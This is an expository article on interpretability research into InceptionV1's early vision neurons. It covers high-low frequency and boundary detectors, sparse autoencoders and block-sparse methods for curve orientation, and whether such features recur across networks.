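There were two obvious ways to build an oriented texture detector. Units in conv2d2 might already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction, and a mixed3a neuron could add up several of them along a line. Alternatively, conv2d2 units might respond to fine or coarse texture in any direction, and the mixed3a neuron could get its orientation purely from their spatial arrangement.

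The weights support the second design. The strongest inputs to 3a:110 fall into two clusters, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. One cluster excites 3a:110 on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other detectors use the same two clusters in different spatial arrangements.

To check that the clusters were not just a pattern they had picked out by eye, Schubert and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few smaller ones. With two factors, the approximation is:

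W(c → n; i, j) ≈ H_c · S_H(n; i, j) + L_c · S_L(n; i, j)

Here c is a channel in conv2d2, n is a high-low frequency detector, and (i, j) is a position in the detector's 3×3 grid of weights. H_c and L_c are nonnegative and measure how strongly the channel belongs to the high-frequency and low-frequency groups. The grids S_H and S_L show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. For six detectors, the formula replaces 192 × 9 × 6 = 10,368 weights with 492 numbers.

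The factorisation always returns as many factors as requested, so getting two proves little. A more informative test was to measure each factor's response to images with a single frequency throughout. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the pattern's orientation. The grids S_H and S_L were also nearly opposite in sign. Where fine texture excites a detector, coarse texture inhibits it, so the effects of a uniform texture of either kind should largely cancel out.

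Schubert and colleagues noticed that the weights resemble a Sobel filter, a classic hand-designed edge filter with a column of positive weights on one side and a column of negative weights on the other. The circuit therefore detects edges, much like the three-by-three filter described earlier, but in a map of texture instead of brightness.

The weights may factor so neatly partly because of the architecture. A 1×1 bottleneck precedes the 3×3 filters, so the weights are already a product of two smaller tables. But the group found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck, so that can't be the whole explanation. Individual channels also complicate the account, such as conv2d2:181, which responds to a contrast between textures and has its own direction. If 3a:70 used that direction, its weights from this channel should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead they follow the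 high-frequency pattern, as if the channel were another detector of fine texture.

### From frequency to object boundaries

In mixed3b, high-low frequency detectors mostly feed boundary detectors, which respond where one object ends and another begins. For example, 3b:345 responds to vertical boundaries. Its inputs include edges, colour contrasts, units that respond to the ends of lines, and high-low frequency detectors, with positive weights along a vertical line.

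Some of the high-low frequency detectors that excite 3b:345 respond to fine texture on the left, and others to fine texture on the right. Their sum keeps the location of the change in texture but not its direction, just as a complex Gabor does not distinguish which side of an edge is lighter. This is also why fine-texture units in conv2d2 seem to have no influence on 3b:345 in the multiplied weights.

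High-low frequency detectors also contribute through inhibition. Neuron 3b:314 responds to two boundaries at once, and these detectors inhibit it when they respond to a boundary where the surface should continue without a break.

Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b neurons by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries of some kind. The others include units for textures, bumps, hourglass shapes and lines. Boundary detection is the most important use of the high-low frequency detectors, but they also supply general information about texture to many other neurons.

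Combining cues makes a boundary detector more useful than an edge detector because boundaries show up in different ways. A black cat on a white sofa has a strong brightness edge, while a brown bird against a blurred brown hedge may differ from its background only in frequency. The label "object boundary" still somewhat overstates what 3b:345 detects. Its inputs are cues that usually accompany an object's edge, and a watermark on a plain wall would supply some of them.

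### Detecting the absence of colour

Before mixed3a, InceptionV1's colour units mostly respond to a contrast between two opposite colours, such as blue and yellow. In mixed3a, some units respond to the absence of colour. The OpenAI group found that almost all the large weights into one of these black-and-white detectors are negative and come from units that respond to colours. The group summarised the computation as NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR ...).

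A neuron can compute this with a positive bias and nothing but inhibition. With two colour units, weights of −1 and a bias of 1, the output is max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂):

| Colour unit 1 | Colour unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | 0 | ½ |

The last row shows that a pale colour only partly suppresses the unit. This simplified unit needs the positive bias because its weights are negative and its inputs never go below zero, so it would otherwise never fire. In the curve circuit, by contrast, the neuron's behaviour is explained mainly by which earlier units excite it. The attribution method from the curve study would also work poorly here because it multiplies each input's activation by its weight. When the unit fires most strongly, the colour units are inactive, so every product is zero and there is nothing to draw.

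Some kinds of object appear in black-and-white photographs more often than others, so a lack of colour gives later layers some information about an image's category. The OpenAI group found a unit in a later layer that responds to black-and-white portraits.

### Building a fur detector

In mixed3b, the OpenAI group found units that respond to fur parting, like the hair on a person's head. These units take input from mixed3a units that the group calls fur precursors, which respond to fur-like texture lying in a particular direction. The weights arrange the fur precursors so that their directions converge.

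A hair-parting detector resembles the three-cell arch detector, which had a rising line on the left and a falling line on the right, because the strands on either side of a parting also slope in opposite directions. The two detectors differ in their inputs. A fur precursor responds to a patch full of roughly parallel hairs, whereas a curve detector should respond less when parallel lines surround its contour. The same spatial arrangement can therefore produce a shape detector or a texture detector, depending on its input units.

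The OpenAI group suspected that fur detectors exist because ImageNet contains so many dogs. This is plausible, since the way fur parts shows how it lies on a body, but the circuit alone doesn't prove it. Training a similar network on photographs without animals would test it directly.

### Triangles, whiskers and units without names

People labeled these neurons by looking at pictures and weights for anywhere from a few minutes to hours. The OpenAI group calls its families ad hoc and says that some are only categories of convenience. In three cases from the same layers, the label is accurate in one sense and misleading in another.

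The group found triangle detectors in mixed3a, built from line detectors in conv2d2, but reports that later layers often seem to use them as detectors of several edges, or together with many other units to detect convex outlines. This could happen if corners are much more common than triangles. Suppose a unit outputs 3 for a full triangle and 2 for a corner with only two sides. If 1,000 patches include one with a triangle and 50 with a corner, triangles contribute 3 to the unit's total output and corners contribute 100. The next layer then receives 97% of the unit's output from corners, even though triangles excite the unit most.

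The second case is 3b:372. Network Dissection, an automatic labelling method, associates this neuron with cats, but the OpenAI group thinks it detects whiskers that point left. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, explain how the method assigns labels:

1. Run the network on a collection of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel.
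2. For each neuron, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and mark the regions above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area where the neuron's regions overlap the concept's regions by the total area that either of them covers. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. If the best score is above 0.04, give the neuron that concept as its label.

The threshold is low enough that a neuron that detects only part of an object can be labeled a detector of the whole object. Suppose a cat covers 10,000 pixels and a neuron marks only a 500-pixel patch around its whiskers. The score for "cat" is the overlap divided by the combined area, or 500/10,000 = 0.05, which is above the threshold. The dataset's labels also leave out positions such as "left", so the method cannot express a direction.

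Bau and colleagues found that the method worked less well in lower layers. They asked people to judge its labels for the neurons in an AlexNet trained on scenes, counting only neurons that people could interpret. Judges accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first, where they accepted 82% of human descriptions. The method's vocabulary had too few words for simple patterns.

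The "whiskers" label may be wrong. A fan of thin lines could also come from grass, wires or the teeth of a comb, and the group says only that the neuron "appears" to detect whiskers. Testing the neuron on drawings of such fans without a cat, and on photographs of cats with their whiskers covered, would show how specific it is.

The third case is the many mixed3b units that the OpenAI group could not describe well. Some seemed to partly detect animal parts but still responded to many other things. The units in this group may be polysemantic, respond to one property that nobody has named, or carry partial evidence that makes sense only in combination with other units. More work, for example with sparse autoencoders, might explain some of them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders only to the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels.

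### What excites a neuron and what the network uses it for

A neuron's label can describe the inputs that raise its activation or the effect of that activation on later layers. Photographs, drawings and optimised images provide evidence about which inputs raise the activation. Outgoing weights and experiments that change or remove the neuron's output provide evidence about its effect on later layers.

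Curves excite curve detectors, and units for circles and spirals take input from them, so the name fits both what the detectors respond to and how the network uses them. "High-low frequency detector" describes what the units respond to, but the network mainly uses them to detect boundaries. "Triangle detector" is a defensible description of what excites a unit most strongly, but probably a poor description of how the network uses it.

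In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 directions in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Some of the directions that contribute most to recognising an animal are active everywhere in the picture except on the animal. Their activity disappears when the researchers cover the animal, and a classifier trained on DINOv2's output uses that activity as evidence that the animal is present. These directions are therefore not the background detectors that their location in the picture suggests.

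Among the directions that matter most for estimating depth from a single photograph, Fel and colleagues found a group sensitive to abrupt changes in fine detail, which they compare to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors. This makes sense because a camera focuses at one distance, so a change from sharp to blurred often marks a change in depth. The same signal could be useful both for estimating depth and for recognising dogs.

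Outgoing weights show which units a neuron can influence, but not how much that influence affects the network's final answer. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) likewise criticizes Network Dissection for matching neurons to concepts without testing whether removing a neuron would affect how the network handles its concept. For 3b:372, one could set the channel to zero and check whether the scores for cats fall more than those for other animals.

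Boundary detectors combine several cues, however, so removing the high-low frequency detectors might change little in most photographs, where a brightness edge or a change of colour marks the same outline. A small effect would therefore be hard to interpret. A fair test would use images in which sharpness is the only difference between an object and its background.

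## Curve orientation: ten separate features or one continuous one

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are unevenly spaced, which leaves two large gaps at the top of the circular plot in *Curve Detectors* and smaller ones at the bottom. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once, called "double curve detectors", only partly fill these gaps.

The gaps are odd, because curves in photographs come at every angle. If detecting some orientations is useful to the network, detecting the rest should be useful too. InceptionV1 may have features for the missing orientations but store them in superposition, so nobody would find them by looking at one neuron at a time. Or it may not divide orientation into separate features at all. The ten neurons would then all measure one quantity that varies continuously around the circle, and a gap between two neurons would not mean that a feature is missing.

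### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation vector x, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i, where f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + c_i)

Each d_i is a direction in the layer's activation space, and f_i(x) is the activation of feature i. The weights e_i and the constant c_i determine this activation, just as weights and a bias do for an ordinary neuron, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

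L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i(x) · |d_i|

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model, the first term is the error in rebuilding x and the second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its strength. Multiplying by the length |d_i| prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty simply by using longer directions and smaller activations.

Suppose a left-facing curve produces an activation of 0.8 in one neuron and 0.6 in another. An SAE could rebuild this exactly with one direction per neuron, for a penalty of (0.8 + 0.6)λ = 1.4λ. It could also use the single direction (0.8, 0.6) with an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. The single direction has the lower penalty, so the SAE can find a feature that the network has spread over two neurons.

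### Curve features in the gaps

Liv Gorton trained SAEs on all five layers of early vision for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. In mixed3b, the SAE for the 5×5 branch had eight features per neuron, or 768 in total. Training used five billion activations sampled from ten positions in each ImageNet training image. Most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often.

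Gorton also found that the available PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 had a slightly different normalisation layer from the original. This changed the model's behaviour significantly, so a comparison with the neurons described in 2020 would have been of little use without a correction.

Gorton then drew curves over a range of orientations and radii, as the 2020 study had done, and measured each feature's response. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the circular plot by responding to orientations that no single curve neuron covers. The 5×5 branch therefore contains information about these curves that a single direction can pick out.

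The double curve neurons were a natural test because the OpenAI group already suspected they were polysemantic. For 3b:359, the three features with the largest weights on the neuron were a left curve, a right curve and a leftover feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected the leftover feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the leftover feature fell, while the maximum activations of the left and right curve features grew.

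The earlier arithmetic suggests why. If the leftover feature lies mainly along the axis of 3b:359, rebuilding a left curve with it requires a second feature for the remainder, and the two together incur a larger penalty than a single matching direction. The result also counts against another explanation, that left and right curves usually appear together in photographs. If they did, a joint feature would reduce the penalty, because two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2λ, while one joint direction with an activation of √2 incurs 1.41λ. The leftover feature should then have grown with λ. This is decent evidence that the network represents the two curves separately, though it comes from one neuron and three SAEs.

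The SAE also split channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. This is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than the split of conv2d1's channel 44 into gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors, because a boundary with fur on one side is a type of boundary. An SAE with spare capacity might split 3b:376 only because two narrow features describe the data better than one broad one.

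Gorton calls the work a very early report consisting of examples. Gorton believes these examples represent a general trend but does not defend that claim systematically, so we cannot tell from the paper what share of neurons an SAE would improve on.

A later version of the paper also revises the set-up's assumption that each feature stays within one branch of the layer. When Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated features had about 80% of their positive weight there, and others had almost none. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the original set-up probably suits curves better than it suits most other features.

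### Building rotation into the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder's loss does not connect a curve at 30 degrees with the same curve at 60 degrees, so a person has to notice afterwards that the two features belong to one family. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) instead makes rotation part of the training.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an SAE that learns one set of features for several sets of activations, such as those of different layers. A group crosscoder uses one layer's activations on transformed copies of the same image. Gorton used 32 copies, made up of 16 rotations 22.5 degrees apart and a mirrored version of each. For each chosen point in the image, the method collects the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 copies. Mixed3b has 480 channels, so each point gives 32 × 480 = 15,360 numbers.

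The encoder receives only the 480 activations from the untransformed image, x₀, and the decoder has to predict all 15,360:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x₀) · D_i

D_i consists of 32 segments, each giving the direction of feature i in one transformed copy. The loss has the same form as an SAE's, and with only one copy the method is an ordinary SAE. If the feature is an upward arch, one segment predicts the activations for the arch after a quarter turn, and another for the arch upside down. A single feature therefore contains all the rotated versions of a detector.

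Rotating such a feature only changes the order of its segments. To check whether two features are transformed versions of each other, Gorton tried all 32 reorderings and kept the highest cosine similarity. On a two-dimensional map based on these similarities, the features formed distinct clusters, most of which matched families the OpenAI group had named by hand. One cluster, of divots and corners, ranged continuously from angular to curved shapes.

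A map of an ordinary SAE's features showed structure among the curve detectors, but the divisions between families were much fuzzier than in the group crosscoder's map. The two maps used different similarity measures, however. Gorton compared the ordinary SAE's features with plain cosine similarity, while the measure used for the group crosscoder ignores rotation and reflection, so it would bring rotated copies together even if the crosscoder's dictionary were no better.

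Comparing the segments of a single feature with one another also shows the feature's symmetry. Gorton did this for three features of decreasing curvature. A curve feature's segments matched only after a full turn of 360 degrees, while a line feature's matched after 180 degrees. These are the symmetries expected of curves and lines, so the result is a useful check on the method, which was given no information about which features were lines.

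Group crosscoders treat a family of features as one unit, but they don't show how many orientations the network distinguishes. Gorton chose to use 16 rotations, and a finer set would have produced features with more segments. Gorton mentions evidence from another experiment that the curve features form a manifold, a curved set of points in activation space along which orientation varies.

### One block for every orientation

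In June 2026, Fel and colleagues dropped the assumption that a feature is a single direction. Cammarata is one of the co-authors. They propose that an activation vector is a sum of a few blocks plus noise:

x = Σ z_g · D_g + noise

A block g is a group of b directions that switch on and off together. The rows of D_g are these directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1, and z_g holds their b coordinates, which can be negative. The sum includes only active blocks. Sparsity applies to the number of active blocks, so an active block can use all its coordinates without further penalty.

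The vector z_g separates two pieces of information that an SAE feature combines. Its length measures how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates identify which version of the concept it is. For a curve, the length would reflect whether a curve is present, and the coordinates would give its orientation.

Fel and colleagues call the method a block-sparse featurizer and describe three versions. The one they applied to InceptionV1 works as follows:

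1. Compute the coordinates of every block as z_g = γ · x · D_gᵀ, where γ is a learned scaling factor shared by all blocks.
2. Keep the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and set the rest to zero.
3. Add up z_g · D_g over the remaining blocks to rebuild x.
4. Adjust the directions and γ to reduce the squared error. An extra term in the loss trains the next-longest blocks to rebuild whatever the chosen ones missed.
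5. Every 20 training steps, make the directions in each block perpendicular again, because they drift.

The coordinates do not pass through a ReLU. With a ReLU, a block of two directions could reach only the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, so it could not cover a whole circle.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known features. They made 128 features, half single directions and half shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, and mixed four at a time. The blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each feature on average, while an ordinary SAE recovered about 53%, even when they matched each shape with several SAE features. Because they generated the data from the same model that the method assumes, the result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives little evidence about whether InceptionV1 satisfies them.

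Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and showed InceptionV1 drawings of curves at all orientations. A single block stayed active for all of them, while each neuron and each SAE feature covered only a narrow range of orientations. They conclude that the neurons and the SAE features both give "a fractured view of a unified manifold".

### Harmonics of a curve's orientation

As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed loop in its 16-dimensional space. Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into harmonics. For orientation θ, harmonic ω depends on cos(ωθ) and sin(ωθ), so it goes around its own circle ω times while the curve turns once. The first harmonic accounted for 59% of the loop's variance, the second for 18% and the third for 12%.

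If each harmonic traces a perfect circle of radius 1, some orientations have these coordinates:

| Orientation of the curve | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0, 1) |
| 150° | (−0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, −0.87) | (0, 1) |
| 210° | (−0.87, −0.50) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0, −1) |

In the first harmonic, 30 and 210 degrees are opposite points. In the second, both are at (0.50, 0.87), because twice 210 is 420, which is a full turn plus 60. A neuron that takes input only from the second harmonic therefore responds the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The third harmonic separates 30 from 210 degrees but puts 30 and 150 degrees at the same point.

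The first harmonic is enough to identify every orientation, but the other two help distinguish similar curves. Two curves 36 degrees apart have a similarity of cos 36° = 0.81 in the first harmonic alone. Combining the three harmonics in the measured proportions lowers the similarity to (0.59 × 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.31 − 0.12 × 0.31) / 0.89 ≈ 0.56. This makes the curves easier to tell apart, but it takes six dimensions instead of two.

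Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why the responses of some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, the response to the opposite curve is weaker than the main response, so those neurons would have to combine the first and second harmonics. For example, a neuron that gives the first harmonic a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7 scores 1 for its preferred curve, 0.4 for the opposite curve and −0.7 for curves at right angles to it. This description of the response is compatible with the explanation of how the weights produce it, in which an arch unit without inhibition responds slightly to a cup.

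Enough harmonics can reproduce any loop, so finding them in a loop proves nothing by itself. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the measured harmonics with those the same block produced from two artificial inputs. One input contained only the first harmonic. The other replaced everything outside the first harmonic with random noise of the same strength, which made up 56% of the input's variance. The first input produced no higher harmonics, and the second put only about 0.04% of the variance into each. The measured second and third harmonics were more than 300 times larger, so neither noise nor the block itself can account for them.

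### How separate readings cover a circle

A set of ordinary neurons can produce a family of curve detectors from a single circle. Suppose that each neuron reads the first harmonic in one direction φ and has a bias of −0.8:

r = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

The neuron fires only for curves within about 37 degrees of φ. Ten such neurons, 36 degrees apart, cover the whole circle. The responses of four of them are:

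| Orientation of the curve | φ = 0° | φ = 36° | φ = 72° | φ = 108° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| 54° | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

As the curve turns, each neuron's activation falls while the next one's rises, as in the joint tuning curve from 2020. If the neuron at 72 degrees were removed, a curve at that angle would produce an activation of only 0.01 in each of the two neighbouring neurons, which would look like a gap on a circular plot. But the curve's position on the circle, (0.31, 0.95), is as far from the centre as any other, so the curve is as well represented as before. An SAE trained on the same circle could place a feature at 72 degrees, which would seem to be a missing curve detector.

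The bias also stops the neurons from firing for faint curves. If the contrast is halved, the point moves halfway to the centre and the largest possible sum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. None of the ten neurons fires, even though the point is still away from the centre.

An SAE can reconstruct the circle more accurately by dividing it among more features. Suppose it can use only one feature at a time to rebuild a point on the circle. With ten evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is 18 degrees from the nearest one, and the SAE misses 9.5% of that point's squared length. The worst-case error falls to 2.4% with 20 directions and 0.6% with 40. The number of curve features therefore grows with the size of the dictionary, although the circle itself hasn't changed.

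Fel and colleagues describe this tiling as predictable when a method that assumes separate directions is applied to a curved feature. If they are right, the number of curve features an SAE finds depends on its dictionary size and penalty strength as well as on InceptionV1.

The Goodfire post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes three ways SAE features can cover a curved shape. In "shattering", each region of the shape has its own feature. In "compact capture", a few shared features act as coordinates for the whole shape. For a circle, four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees would be enough, with at most two active at a time. In "dilution", a moderate number of features cover overlapping regions.

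Goodfire found all three on artificial data by changing how many directions the SAE could use for each reconstruction. In activations from real networks, it found dilution. In its example of a temperature manifold in a language model, one feature fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that temperature forms a continuous scale.

### Whether the method decides the answer

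An SAE describes a circle as a set of directions because it can only represent features as directions. A block-sparse featurizer has a similar bias towards blocks, so finding one block for curves doesn't by itself show that the network has one curve feature. The ten neurons' axes span only ten dimensions, so they would all fit in a 16-dimensional block. Because neighbouring curve neurons fire together, a method that favours having few active blocks would tend to put them in one block even if the network used each neuron separately.

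The closed loop is weak evidence for a continuous feature too. A network like InceptionV1 is a continuous function of its input pixels, so rotating any drawing, even one of a teapot, through 360 degrees must trace a closed loop in activation space. The case for a continuous feature needs evidence that the curve loop takes up few dimensions, that many different curves trace the same loop, and that later layers use position on the loop.

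The higher harmonics also don't show whether curve orientation is ten separate features or one continuous one, because separate detectors produce them too. The table compares the share of variance in each harmonic in Fel and colleagues' measurements with the share calculated from the formula for r for the ten neurons in the tiling example.

| Response to turning a curve | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
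|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The recovered block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise, through the same block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Ten neurons from the tiling example | 38% | 29% | 19% | 9% |

The ten neurons take only the first harmonic as input, yet their outputs come close to InceptionV1's raw response. The bias and the ReLU turn a cosine into a narrow bump, which contains higher harmonics. The neurons' spacing doesn't affect each harmonic's share, because moving a bump around the circle changes the phases of its harmonics but not their strength. The noise test rules out random fluctuation, but not a family of narrowly tuned detectors, which is how Cammarata and colleagues originally described these neurons.

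The data fit both descriptions, so the choice between them depends on which one explains the data more compactly. Fel and colleagues measured this for another network, the vision transformer DINOv3, by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, including the bits needed to identify the active parts. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same total number of directions has to identify 32 active directions out of 16,384, which takes about 330 bits.

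Larger blocks require more coordinates, so the saving doesn't keep growing with block size. For DINOv3, the total was lowest with two to four directions per block. Blocks used only about three dimensions on average, even when Fel and colleagues allowed them 16. They caution that the exact optimum is uncertain because block sizes near it gave similar totals. They did not report this comparison for InceptionV1's curves, the case most useful for this question.

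The continuous description of curve orientation explains why the neurons can be unevenly spaced without the network losing information, why an SAE can keep finding more curve features, and why intermediate orientations produce responses in two neurons at once. It also suggests how double curve neurons might work, depending on the angle between the two curves that excite them. If the two curves for 3b:359 are exactly 180 degrees apart, the neuron may be responding to the second harmonic of orientation. If they are 120 degrees apart, it could be responding to the third. At other angles, superposition of two separate curve responses is the more natural explanation, and Gorton's split of the neuron into two single curves fits it.

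The main disadvantage of describing curve orientation as one continuous feature is that it leaves out the thresholds. The circle does not show that 3b:379 does not fire on 89% of image patches, or which curves are too faint to activate it. Predicting what mixed4a receives requires knowing about the ten ReLUs.

### Whether the ten neurons are still real units

Fel and colleagues write that the many separate curve features are an artefact of the method and not a property of the network. This is plausible for SAE features, since a researcher chooses the SAE's size and penalty, but harder to defend for the ten neurons. InceptionV1's training produced those neurons, and each has its own ReLU and outgoing weights. The network computes curve orientation through them, whatever the best description of curve orientation is.

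The hand-built network in *Curve Circuits* also supports treating the neurons as separate features, because a description in terms of neurons was detailed enough to rebuild the computation, at least for plain drawings. But the same rule sets the weights for the whole family, so a version with 12 or 20 neurons would presumably have worked as well.

The evidence for the curve manifold is weaker on this point. Fel and colleagues describe their InceptionV1 analysis as purely statistical, so they did not change the block's contents and observe the effect on the network's output. They did run such experiments on SDXL, an image generator. Moving through a block for pretzels or hats during generation changed the pictures smoothly and kept them recognisable. This makes it more likely that blocks are useful for control in general, but SDXL is a very different network from InceptionV1, and the experiments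 did not involve curves.

The closest thing to a causal test of one continuous feature against ten separate ones comes from a language model. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last line break. A dictionary method related to SAEs found ten features for this count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and two features are active for most counts. The researchers compare these features with curve detectors.

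They then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of its variance. The ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature, so the features and the curve contained nearly the same information.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the few dimensions that contain the curve, which greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the model's activation with the average for a different count, within the six dimensions only, changed whether the model predicted a line break. They also found attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, that rotate the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the line width. This rotation acts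 on the whole curve at once and would be much more awkward to describe as a long list of connections between features.

Gurnee and colleagues regard features and geometry as two valid descriptions of one mechanism. They say that splitting a curve into features imposes a "complexity tax", because a person then has many small parts and interactions to interpret. But they also report that they made little progress until they looked at the features and learned which quantities the model was tracking. Working with the manifold directly takes a lot of research time and is difficult when nobody knows which variable to look for. Similarly, researchers learned from the ten curve detector neurons in 2020 that orientation was the variable to vary.

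They also offer an explanation for the ripples in such curves. Suppose that a model needs 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. That would normally take about 150 dimensions. If one squeezes the vectors into five dimensions while preserving as much of the pattern as possible, the similarity dips below zero with distance and then rises again. The resulting curve bends through several dimensions instead of lying flat. Higher harmonics in InceptionV1's curve block could have the same cause, with the network using a few extra dimensions to distinguish orientations more sharply.

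The analogy is limited because the ten counting features came from a dictionary method, while the ten curve detectors are neurons. One could test the question directly in InceptionV1 by taking a photograph with a curve at 30 degrees, replacing the block's contribution with the one for 120 degrees, and checking whether the circle and spiral units in later layers respond as if the curve had turned. One could then silence only the curve neuron nearest to 30 degrees. If later units barely react because neighbouring neurons compensate, the family is the better causal unit. If the later layers lose the curve, that neuron carries its orientation almost alone.

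## The same detectors in other networks and in animal brains

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed a claim they named universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If InceptionV1's curve detectors were instead an accident of its design or training run, understanding them would help little with any other network. Olah and colleagues called the claim speculative and deliberately stated it in a strong form, following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, one of them badly wrong.

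"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" argues that research on circuits could continue without universality, but would take a different form. If the same features appeared in every network, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and apply it to each new network. If not, they would have to choose a few important networks to study and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year.

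### Three versions of the claim

The word "analogous" leaves room for at least three claims, which need different evidence:

| Version | What recurs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Networks represent the same property, with one neuron or several | Matching responses to controlled stimuli in several networks |
| Circuits | Networks compute the property in the same way | Matching patterns of weights between matching features |
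| Single neurons | Each network gives the property its own neuron | Matching individual neurons, without combining channels |

Suppose one network has a neuron for left-facing curves and another for right-facing curves, with activations L and R. A second network has two neurons with activations 2L + R and L + 2R. Neither neuron in the second network detects only left-facing curves. But doubling the first activation, subtracting the second and dividing by three gives L, so a later layer can use the feature just as easily. The two networks therefore have the same features, although their individual neurons don't match.

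Correlated activations do not establish even the claim about features. Other researchers had already found that different networks develop highly correlated neurons, but Olah and colleagues point out that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could correlate strongly. Suppose 50 patches in 1,000 contain fur, 40 of those 50 also contain a dog's body, and no other patches do. Two detectors that output 1 for their own target and 0 otherwise would have a correlation of about 0.89, yet a photograph of a bear would activate only the fur detector. Curve detectors in another network therefore need the kind of tests that 3b:379 went through, with drawn curves and hand-labelled patches.

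### Other convolutional networks

The evidence that different networks learn the same detectors is best for the first layer, where Gabor filters and colour-contrast units are common in networks trained on photographs. The set of filters still depends on the network's design. Shang and colleagues measured pairs of opposite filters in AlexNet, and these pairs disappeared when the researchers replaced the ReLU with a function that keeps both positive and negative values.

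Olah and colleagues showed feature visualizations of similar-looking curve detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four classifiers with quite different designs. They also reported that a couple of low-level features recurred in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not invested enough in comparing networks to give confident answers.

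Pictures of units that look alike suggest that curve detectors recur across networks, but they do not show how the units respond to weak curves, whether each family covers all orientations, or how the weights produce the responses. Combing, the presence of short lines perpendicular to the curve, is slightly stronger evidence that the detectors match, because nothing in the definition of a curve detector requires it. Its recurrence could mean that the networks share a way of computing curves, or only that they learned from similar photographs.

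The group planned a fuller comparison of curve detectors across models. It was to be the third of three articles on that family in the online journal Distill, after the 2020 study of curve detectors and *Curve Circuits*. The journal's index of the series on InceptionV1 lists nine articles, and the comparison is not among them. According to the index, every vision model the group had explored in detail contains neurons that detect curves, but this claim still lacks the systematic study the group planned.

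High-low frequency detectors have better support. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues matched InceptionV1's detectors with individual neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, not with combinations of neurons chosen to imitate the original. The preferred orientations differ between networks, but each network has a family of detectors that covers the full circle. They also found three candidate detectors, each for a different direction, in an AlexNet trained on scenes.

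The detectors sit at similar depths, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. This similarity is less striking than it sounds because AlexNet has only eight layers of weights, so moving a unit by one layer would change its relative depth by more than ten percentage points. Independent evidence does support the AlexNet match, since Entezari and Bair had found units of this kind in the same network's second layer using a different method.

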